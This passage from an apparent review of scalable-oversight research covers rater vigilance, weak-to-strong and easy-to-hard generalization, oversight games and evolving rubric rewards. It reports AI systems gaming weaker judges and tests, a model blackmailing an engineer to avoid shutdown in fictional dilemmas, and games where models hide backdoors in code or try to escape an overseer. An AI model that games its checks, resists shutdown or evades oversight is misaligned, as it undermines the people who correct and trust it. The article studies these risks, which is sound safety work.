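None of these judges faced agents that had trained against them. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training by debate reduced cheating compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another experiment they cite, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weaker AI judge.

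### When users stop checking

In all these experiments, researchers asked the raters to judge, but people who use agents for their own work must decide for themselves when to look closely. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about when they stop checking. They checked less when the system had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The users also checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake.

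Some users knew they were being careless, but others noticed only after something went wrong. One started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Several kept sending an agent instructions or approving its actions without reading what it had done, so being active doesn't necessarily mean a user is being careful.

The researchers then watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The introduction had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of the 71 attempts with a recorded result, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 79% of the time.

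Skill in the programming language mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often used agents did no better than others. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that looking longer would have helped, because fixing an error also takes time.

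A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden error came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, people caught it 12 times out of 24. When a task without errors came in between, they caught it once out of 11 times. These numbers are small, but they fit what the interviewees described. A better agent has fewer visible failures, so its users would have fewer reminders to check.

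Developers also train models on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up button. A user who approves a program because it passed the automatic checks tells the developer little about the errors those checks miss.

### Keeping a rater's judgement independent

In one simple protocol, raters record a verdict before they see any help, so developers can keep both the original verdict and any later change. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of this kind with 50 students. Each student will review a piece of research and lock in the review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. Equal time matters because a second look might help even without AI.

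Recording a verdict first may also make people reluctant to change it. In the study of teaching videos, experts revised only 21% of their ratings when the AI judge's output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Revising so rarely protected them from bad advice, but they may have ignored good advice too.

A helper can also show evidence without giving its own conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether AI-written sentences were true, and some people had help from an AI fact-checker. Shi and colleagues, who build on that work, report that people relied on the fact-checker more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. But the helper still selects which evidence to show, so it can mislead by leaving something out.

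Debate presents both sides instead of a single recommendation. It works best if the judge doesn't know which answer the model would have given on its own. Otherwise, Recchia and colleagues warn, the judge may favour that answer before the debate begins.

Developers could also have some raters work without the helper and send their disagreements with the model to an expert. In Shi and colleagues' data, only one of the two, Sonnet or the unaided raters, was right on about 28% of items. An expert who settled all of those correctly would bring accuracy to the 78.0% that the automatic rules couldn't reach. This would be expensive, and it would miss cases where the raters and the model made the same mistake.

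### A trial for a growing capability gap

To show that AI help keeps working, researchers would need to randomly assign raters to get the full help, see only the model's answer, or work alone for the same length of time. The answer-only group is essential because, as Recchia and colleagues argue, a useful method must beat deferring to the model. Researchers should report raters' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

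The researchers would then repeat the trial with stronger models and harder tasks, as long as experts could still mark the answers. If raters still caught as large a share of the model's errors, the help would be keeping pace. Earlier results suggest this will be difficult. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given capability gap between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

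Better models also make the trial harder to run, because they make fewer errors for raters to catch. Suppose raters catch 37% of a model's errors on their own and 47% with AI help. Each group needs to judge about 380 wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Getting that many takes about 1,100 answers from a model that is right 65% of the time and about 7,600 from one that is right 95% of the time. Researchers could plant errors instead, including omissions like those that every system in Litvak's test missed, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those that remain after training.

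The trial should also train an agent on the ratings that people give with AI help, because training would favour any error that both the rater and the AI helper miss. A test on a fixed set of answers can't show how many such errors an agent would learn to make.

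## Does training on easier tasks carry over to harder ones?

Training often carries over further than one would expect from its examples, but the best results come from tasks where the model probably already knew enough and the researchers had the answers. Staged oversight can work in two ways. An agent might learn good behaviour on work people can check and keep it up on work they can't, or people might check one agent, which judges a slightly stronger one, and so on. Experiments support the first approach more strongly, although it worked poorly when the task was to predict human preferences. For the second, the main estimates of the chance of success are roughly one in ten in most settings.

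### Easy examples before a hard test

The early experiments used models that are now long out of date, but later researchers still use their measures. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave a language model eight or ten example questions with answers, then tested it on hard questions. Sometimes the examples were as hard as the test, and sometimes they were easier, such as high-school science before a test in college science. The researchers also tested the model with no examples, and calculated

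supervision gap recovered = (score with easy examples - score with none) / (score with hard examples - score with none)

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy examples. The easy examples then recover 8 of the 10 percentage points gained with hard examples, or 80% of the benefit. In the experiments, this figure was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

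Training on easy examples can even work better, because people make fewer mistakes on them. In one test, easy questions with 10% of the answers wrong worked better as training data than hard questions with 20% wrong. A developer with little expert time might therefore do better to collect careful ratings of easy work than unreliable ratings of hard work.

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples instead bring out knowledge that the model gained from its initial training on huge amounts of text. They also couldn't rule out that this text included some of the test questions. The result is encouraging for agents that already know how to do a task and need to learn that people want it done properly. The researchers acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about unsolved scientific questions, because nobody has reliable answers to test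 the model against.

### A reward model that had seen only easy problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. The researchers used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained a policy to solve problems from the three easier levels and a reward model to judge solutions to those problems step by step. Then they used the reward model on the two harder levels.

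In one method, the policy wrote many solutions to each problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, with a weight that depended on the reward model's score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and two give 15. A simple majority picks 12, but if the first three have weights of 0.2 each and the other two have weights of 0.8 each, 15 wins by 1.6 to 0.6. Weighted voting consistently beat simple majority voting, and by more on the harder problems. This supports Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, at least in mathematics.

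Training the policy to score well with the reward model helped much less on hard problems. In one set of experiments, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easier levels but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the harder ones, or about 41 more easy problems and seven more hard ones on the 500-problem test. With different data and another training algorithm, adding hard problems to the training lowered accuracy on the harder levels from 16.0% to 10.7%. The reward model was useful for choosing among finished solutions but less reliable as a training target.

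The researchers also used problems from all five levels to decide when to stop training, so the answers to some hard problems influenced the result even though the policy never trained on them. Developers wouldn't have such answers for work that nobody can judge.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Human ratings of difficult work will contain mistakes, so staged oversight also depends on what a capable model learns from a fallible teacher. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by using a small model in place of the human rater:

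1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers.
2. The teacher answered new questions, making some mistakes, and a much larger model, the student, trained on its answers.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (student's score - teacher's score) / (ceiling - teacher's score)

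If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling (15 of 30 points). A fraction of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a fraction of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with simple training |
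|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The poor result for reward models matters most for human ratings, because these models predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work badly for models much more capable than people unless researchers improved it.

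One reason is that students copy their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

The researchers got better results on the language questions when they also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works when the student is right and the teacher is wrong, but it would be a risky way to train an agent on human preferences, since the agent might confidently overrule people about what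 they want.

A high score on this measure can also overstate how much the teacher helped. Hase and colleagues argue that the baseline should be the student's score without any training on the task. If the teacher scores 60%, the untrained student 75%, the trained student 76% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered is 16/20, or 80%. Yet training on the teacher's answers raised the student's score by only one point out of a possible five.

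Burns and colleagues give two reasons why future systems may be harder to teach than their student models were. The students had already been trained on large amounts of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for abilities beyond any person's. A very capable model will also probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, so imitating its raters may be easier for it than imitating a small model was for the students.

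### What later work found

A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also found that the teacher limits the student. It derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Consistent with the 2023 experiments, it also warns against training the student for too long.

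In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much higher score. Two of its researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. The company then gave the problem to AI agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes them as nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared forum and access to a server that evaluated their attempts. The agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000.

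The result held for the models and chat data the agents had worked on. According to the news site gentic.news, the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to its production model Claude Sonnet. This makes the 97% figure a poor guide to how well the method would work elsewhere, though it may still have had some effect on Claude Sonnet. The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. In its technical report, Anthropic says the main difficulty is now to design measures that agents can improve on without merely fitting the test.

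### Learning to behave well in new situations

An agent's good conduct also needs to carry over. In 2025 Anthropic found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model that learned it was about to be shut down might blackmail an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The test covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

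| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The training examples were ordinary conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model advised the user on what to do. In the test, the model itself had to act. The training therefore changed how the model acted in a situation quite unlike the examples, and it used less than a twentieth of the data.

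The difference was clearer in separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the kind of case a test uses can hide a problem without solving it. The model then passes the test, so developers can no longer use it to detect the problem.

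Advice worked only when the answers were good. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time. The researchers suspect the explanations mattered because they taught the model why some actions are better than others.

This is strong evidence that good conduct can carry over to a different kind of situation, but weaker evidence that it carries over to harder work. Anyone can recognise blackmail, so people could have marked the test themselves. The experiments also used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

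Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less encouraging that December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the most obvious method Kutasov and colleagues tried also carried over badly, and they tried many variants before finding one that carried over well. Developers therefore can't assume new training will carry over just because an earlier method did.

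### When each agent judges the next

Burns and colleagues had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, which taught the largest. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the small model teach the large ones directly, especially for the largest students. In early tests, it helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on human preferences. Chess was the one task where a wider gap between teacher and student had clearly hurt results, so smaller steps had the most room to help there.

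Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how chains would perform if the stronger agent was trying to defeat its overseer. They had language models play four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful flaw in a program and another inspects the program.
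- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while another model tries to stop it.

Each model had a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. The skill ratings work like chess ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's skill - overseer's skill)/400))

Equal skill gives the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer rated 200 points lower has a 24% chance.

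Engels and colleagues assume that skill in a game rises with general ability between two plateaus. Below some level of ability, a player can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above a higher level, extra ability doesn't help because the player already plays perfectly, as in noughts and crosses. The researchers checked this with a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 16 can always win on the next turn, because the opponent can only raise it to between 17 and 20. The same reasoning gives 11, 6 and 1 as the earlier targets. Once a model has worked this out, more general ability won't help it win.

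Between the plateaus, skill at a task rises linearly with general ability, but it can rise faster for the overseer or for the AI being overseen. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about as persuasive, which favours the overseer. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than overseers. Better attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

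### How many steps a chain should have

People can chain oversight by starting with a trusted model that oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Using more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so it also adds chances to fail.

To see when the extra steps are worthwhile, suppose the final agent is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each side's skill rises by one point for every point of general ability. The game may also favour the overseer, giving it a higher skill rating than an opponent of equal general ability.

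| Steps | Success if the game favours the overseer by 600 points | Success if it favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 61% | Below 0.01% |

The best number of steps depends on the gap in general ability, the advantage built into the game, and how quickly each side's skill rises. Four steps are much better than one when the game gives the overseer a large advantage. If it has no advantage, the overseer is always the weaker player, so each extra step adds another game it will probably lose. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for wider ones, because the attackers' skill rose faster.

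For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% chance of success in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. With a gap of that size on Chatbot Arena, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. The chances of success generally fell as the gap grew. Debate's figure is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a random player in the other games would almost never win.

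The researchers measured single games, fitted lines to the results and used those lines to calculate how well the best chain would do, without running any of these chains. They assumed that each step succeeds or fails independently, that neither side reaches the upper plateau, and that an agent is trustworthy once its overseer has won.

The games also only loosely resemble the rating of real work. Researchers told the opposing models to deceive, and most agents doing ordinary work presumably aren't trying to, so the figures don't imply that raters would get nine out of ten verdicts wrong. But these opponents hadn't trained against their overseers, whereas an agent trained on human ratings can learn which errors its raters miss. In Wargames, a third model told the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and a model that is good at describing an escape may not be able to carry one out.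 The general ratings come from people's votes on chatbot answers, so they may partly measure how well a model pleases voters.

### Checking work that raters can't judge

If raters can't judge the hard tasks, their approval can't show whether training on easier ones has carried over. Suppose they approve 90% of an agent's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the agent is right 60% of the time, they approve 74% of its answers (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74). Now suppose further training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 70% of them, while the agent's accuracy falls to 50%. Overall approval rises to 80%, and only someone who knows which answers are wrong can detect the decline in accuracy.

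Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for alignment research. Developers might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Since these experiments are hard to judge, they could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts what carries over or a better way to judge the experiments.

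Sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise and experts mark the results, can partly answer this question, as long as neither the raters nor the training process sees the experts' answers. The answers lose their value if researchers consult them too often while developing a method. Burns and colleagues consulted theirs many times, so they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The larger limitation is that sandwiching requires someone who can already do the task.

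Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research problems whose solutions appeared after the agents' training data ended. The agent can't have memorised the result, and a rater can record a verdict on its work before comparing it with what researchers found. Few such problems exist for the newest models, because little research has been finished since their training data ended. There are more for older models, but those models are less like the agents that developers most need to test. An agent could also reach the right answer through bad reasoning or luck, so one success would prove little.

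Developers can also look inside the model. Lindsey argues that this is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but he says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Researchers need cases with known answers to test these tools too.

With enough such cases, developers could measure how quickly carry-over declines as tasks get harder, then use that rate to estimate carry-over to tasks too hard for anyone to mark. Hase and colleagues' drop from 74% to 57% is a small example. But the decline might not continue at the same rate, and the pattern differs between tasks. When Burns and colleagues used a larger student with the same teacher, the student recovered a larger share of the gap on language questions but a smaller share on chess puzzles.

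## Can evaluation criteria be rewritten as the agent learns?

Developers can rewrite the criteria during training. Five methods published in 2026 do this, and they produced better agents than fixed criteria did, usually by a few points. It is less certain that the new criteria measure what people want. A program can detect that a criterion no longer separates one answer from another, but this doesn't show whether its replacement matters.

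### How translation researchers changed their protocol

Machine translation had this problem before chatbots did. Researchers have compared translation systems since 2006 at WMT, an annual evaluation campaign. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes how its protocol changed. Raters first scored translations on five-point scales for meaning and fluency. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked translations against one another, and starting in 2017 they scored them from 0 to 100.

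In 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a system had reached human parity, which they defined as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. Such a result can mean that the translations are equally good, or that the raters can't tell which is better.

For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed some of the same translations to professional translators. When the translators saw one sentence at a time, they thought the human version expressed the Chinese better in 86 of 189 cases, excluding ties. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human version in 104 of 178 cases, a statistically significant preference. One machine-translated article called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat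 Move". Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but the inconsistency is obvious in the full article.

Only four people judged meaning, and the study's raters often disagreed with one another. A separate group who saw only the English preferred the human version even when they judged single sentences, so judging sentences in isolation didn't hide every difference.

Freitag and colleagues went further by asking professionals to mark and classify each error. A perfect sentence scores 0. A major error adds 5 points and most minor errors add 1, so a sentence with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases scores 7. The researchers reused translations from WMT 2020, so only the ratings changed. The table shows where two of the human translations ranked among the ten translations in each language pair.

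| Human translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

WMT originally used researchers and translators as raters for the first pair and crowd workers for the second. Two groups of professionals, using different methods, gave these translations the same ranks. The choice of rater therefore seems to have affected these rankings more than error marking did, although marking errors made the gap between human and machine translations clearer.

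Error marking by professionals later became the usual standard for WMT's tests of automatic scoring methods. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), two or three professionals who could see the full document marked each segment. In 2024 WMT's main translation task adopted a quicker version in which raters highlight major and minor errors, then give an overall score. The 2025 campaign used this version for most of the languages judged by people and kept the full error classification for two language pairs. It also chose harder texts.

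WMT's organisers changed their protocol between annual campaigns, which gave them time to debate the evidence, but an agent can become too capable for its evaluation criteria within a single training run.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric lists the criteria for scoring a piece of work, with points for each. To use one as a reward, developers have a judge model decide which criteria an answer meets, then calculate

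score = points for the criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a medical rubric gives 8 points for listing emergency signs, 5 for plain language and -7 for recommending a dangerous home treatment. An answer that lists the signs in jargon and also recommends the treatment gets 1 point out of a possible 13, or a score of about 0.08. Unlike an ordinary reward model's score, this one comes with reasons that people can read.

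The methods below mostly train the policy by comparing several answers to the same question. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The table shows the training signal that each of three criteria would produce if it were the only one in the rubric. A 1 means the answer meets the criterion.

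| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Training signal for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends seeing a doctor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Lists the emergency signs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1, +1, -1, -1 |
| Uses bullet points | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1, -1, +1, -1 |

A criterion gives no training signal if every answer meets it, even if it is the most important one, or if no answer does. A fixed rubric can therefore be too hard for a weak agent to learn from, then become too easy as the agent improves.

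The first criterion is still worth keeping. If a later version of the agent stops recommending a doctor in some of its answers, the criterion will separate them again and training will correct the lapse. The third criterion separates the answers as well as the second does, but it has almost nothing to do with whether the advice is good.

### One training step in EvoRubrics

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train a policy and a rubric generator together. Both are versions of one small language model with different sets of added parameters. Each step works like this:

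1. The policy writes four answers to a medical question.
2. The generator writes four rubrics for the same question, each with 9 to 11 criteria. It doesn't see the answers.
3. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric, which gives 16 scores.
4. Each answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics. Training adjusts the policy to write more answers like the high-scoring ones.
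5. Each rubric also receives a reward, and training adjusts the generator to write more rubrics like the best ones.

The rubric's reward has four equal parts. The first measures how widely the rubric spreads the answers' scores, and the second measures how much its criteria differ from one another. The third measures how similar the rubric is to one that experts wrote for the question. For the fourth, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the reward is how much their scores on the expert rubric improve.

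After this training, the smaller of two models earned 36.6% of the available points on 1,000 hard medical questions, up from 22.5% before any training. When Ding and colleagues trained it on the expert rubrics alone, it earned 27.8%. The larger model earned 42.3% after this training, compared with 38.3% using the expert rubrics.

Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged both the training and the final test, so the policy may have learned some of that judge's preferences. A version whose generator didn't learn also beat the expert rubrics, so revising the criteria during training accounts for only part of the gain. Training with the full method took 78% longer than training with fixed rubrics.

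### Five ways to revise criteria

Four other methods from 2026 use similar loops but differ in when they revise the criteria and what they leave unchanged.

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the policy for 50 steps and the rubric generator for 50. The method needs no human ratings because it derives preferences from the policy's own answers, for example by assuming that later answers are better than earlier ones. It rewards rubrics that lead a small judge to score the preferred answers higher.

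*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project at Alibaba with a similar name, keeps a set of base rubrics for each question and adds up to ten new criteria. The generator takes the current answers as input when it proposes these criteria. The software removes an added criterion once every answer satisfies it, but never removes the base rubrics.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents that search for information before answering. A rubric model writes three criteria for each action and scores the action against them. Training pushes the scores for all the actions to add up to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For example, an agent might search twice and then answer, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the answer is correct, the total is already right. If it is wrong, the total is 1 too high and training pushes the scores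 down.

The fifth method, RACE, revises rubrics when they stop being informative. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first tested EvoLM's fixed schedule for revising rubrics. Up to step 800, all the answers to a question received the same score on 27% to 32% of test questions. By step 1,000, that share had risen to 44%, so regular revision hadn't solved the problem. RACE starts revising when scores are persistently high and nearly equal. It also checks whether the answers are nearly identical, since a new rubric can't separate copies of one answer.

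| Method | When it revises criteria | What stays fixed | Result | What decides the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | Every step | Expert rubrics, judge | 36.6%, against 27.8% with expert rubrics alone | The judge used in training |
| EvoLM | In blocks of 50 steps | Judge | 69.3%, against 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 | Mostly known answers |
| EvoRubric | Every step | Base rubrics, checking model, judge | 56.3, against 53.2 with criteria from an untrained generator | A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
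| ARCO | Every batch | Known answers, reference for the wording | 42.8%, against 41.0% for the next best method on one test | Known answers |
| RACE | When scores saturate | Judge | 73.0%, against 71.3% for EvoLM | Known answers |

The tests differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, except for RACE and EvoLM, which were compared directly. ARCO had the highest number of exact answers in all six of its settings, but it led the next best method by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, or four to 14 questions out of 500. When Li and colleagues trained their generator first and then froze it, the policy reached 68.3%, so revising the criteria alongside the policy added only one percentage point.

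Results on questions with known answers are the most convincing, because an agent can't raise its score on them by learning a judge's preferences. But developers need rubrics most for work without known answers.

### Keeping new criteria tied to what people want

Rewarding a rubric for spreading out its scores doesn't ensure that it ranks the answers correctly. Suppose a rubric gives four answers, ordered from best to worst, scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A rubric that gave them the same scores in reverse order would have the same standard deviation, so it would get the same reward for spreading them out.

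Some criteria in Ding and colleagues' own examples penalize good answers. A user had asked which signs of severe throat swelling might require urgent drainage. One generated rubric deducted 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh sound caused by a narrowed airway, and another 6 for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. The generator may have put a minus sign in front of good criteria. Averaging four rubrics reduces the effect of one bad rubric, but only if the others don't repeat the mistake.

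Comparison with expert rubrics trains the generator to avoid such errors. Without it, the smaller model in EvoRubrics still scored 34.0% on the hard medical questions, but its score on a second medical test fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%. With the comparison, the second score rose to 60.5%. A developer who used only the first test would have missed most of the damage.

Training on the expert rubrics alone did almost as badly on that second test, at 42.2%. This supports the developers' case for revision, because an agent can also learn to satisfy a fixed rubric in ways that don't carry over to other tests. The best result came from using the expert rubrics to guide the revisions.

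ARCO also limits how far the criteria can move by penalising its rubric model for departing from the wording it learned before reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues added this penalty because the model could otherwise write meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores. The penalty helps keep the criteria readable, but a readable criterion can still be wrong. The known answer at the end of each task is ARCO's stronger protection.

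RACE rewards a new rubric for widening the score gap between two answers in favour of the one the old rubric scored higher. This prevents new criteria from reversing good judgements, but it also preserves bad ones. If the old rubric scored a confident error above a plain correct answer, the new one is rewarded for widening that gap. EvoLM has a related weakness when it assumes that later answers are better. If training has made the policy more persuasive but less accurate, the generator learns criteria that favour the more persuasive, less accurate answers.

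EvoRubric has a separate model check each new criterion for factual mistakes, unsupported requirements and repetition. Three experienced annotators audited the criteria for 20 medical questions that remained at the end of training. They judged 75 of 192 criteria (39%) invalid when the method ran without the checking model, and eight of 157 (5%) with it. Removing the check also lowered the trained model's score on one medical test to 47.8, below the 49.3 it had scored before training.

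The checking model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Freezing it makes sense because it then can't learn to approve whatever the policy now prefers. But as the policy improves, the copy falls further behind and may pass criteria it doesn't understand or reject correct but unfamiliar ones. The audit covered an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions that people could judge, so it doesn't show how well the check would work for an agent more capable than its auditors.

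People's preferences for the final answers were less clear than the benchmark scores. Guan and colleagues compared their agent with one trained on criteria from GPT-4.1, a larger model. On 50 medical questions, raters preferred the new agent overall on 24 and the other on 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters found the new agent's answers more concise and relevant, but more often preferred the other agent's for completeness.

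### Failures that give no signal

Suppose all four answers to a medical question omit the same dangerous drug interaction. The criterion "mentions the interaction" captures what the policy needs to learn, but because all four answers fail it, the generator gets no reward for separating their scores. It would get more for proposing a less important criterion that two of the answers meet.

EvoRubrics partly addresses this. If the policy mentions the interaction when it revises its answers, the generator can earn a reward for the improvement. But the expert rubric measures that improvement, so the generator gets no reward if the experts didn't think of the interaction either.

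The generator must also have learned that the interaction exists. In EvoRubrics, EvoLM, EvoRubric and RACE, the policy and the generator come from the same underlying model, so they probably share some gaps in knowledge. Ding and colleagues warn that training them together may amplify shared biases. A false claim can even become part of the rubric. In one EvoLM example about the largest area for a given perimeter, a single criterion that stated the expected answer, 144, carried 80% of the weight. This makes answers easy to judge, but if the generator had calculated the wrong number, the reward would have favoured every answer with the same mistake.

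A rubric generator can be useful without matching experts perfectly. Li and colleagues tested rubrics from their trained generator on pairs of answers that GPT-4.1 had ranked using expert criteria. The rubrics matched that ranking on 58.4% of the health pairs and 59.3% of the research pairs. Rubrics from GPT-4.1 matched it on 52.5% and 51.0%, where chance would give 50%. The trained generator did better than GPT-4.1, but its agreement with experts is much too low for developers to stop consulting them.

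AI systems can also recognise failures that people miss. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a chatbot gave a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. All three expert annotators gave the reply a passing or good score, but the AI judge flagged it. This is a single example chosen by the developers, but it shows that asking people isn't always safer.

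### Learning criteria from people's corrections

People often discover what they want only when they see a draft, as in the earlier study where people formed criteria while grading. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses these discoveries to write rubrics. An agent produces a draft, and a person comments on it, edits it directly or changes the agent's plan. After each round, a language model turns these actions into criteria, which the person can correct.

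Thirty people used the system for 20 tasks each. Half wrote abstracts for research papers and half made charts. The table shows how the agent's first drafts scored on two kinds of rubric.

| Task | Rubrics written by a model from the instructions | Rubrics that also drew on people's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 98.3% | 82.3% |
| Charts | 88.7% | 66.4% |

People spent time improving abstracts that had scored almost perfectly on the model-written rubrics. This is good evidence that the instructions alone didn't show what people cared about. The size of the gap in scores is less informative, because a draft will almost inevitably score lower on criteria based on someone's corrections to it.

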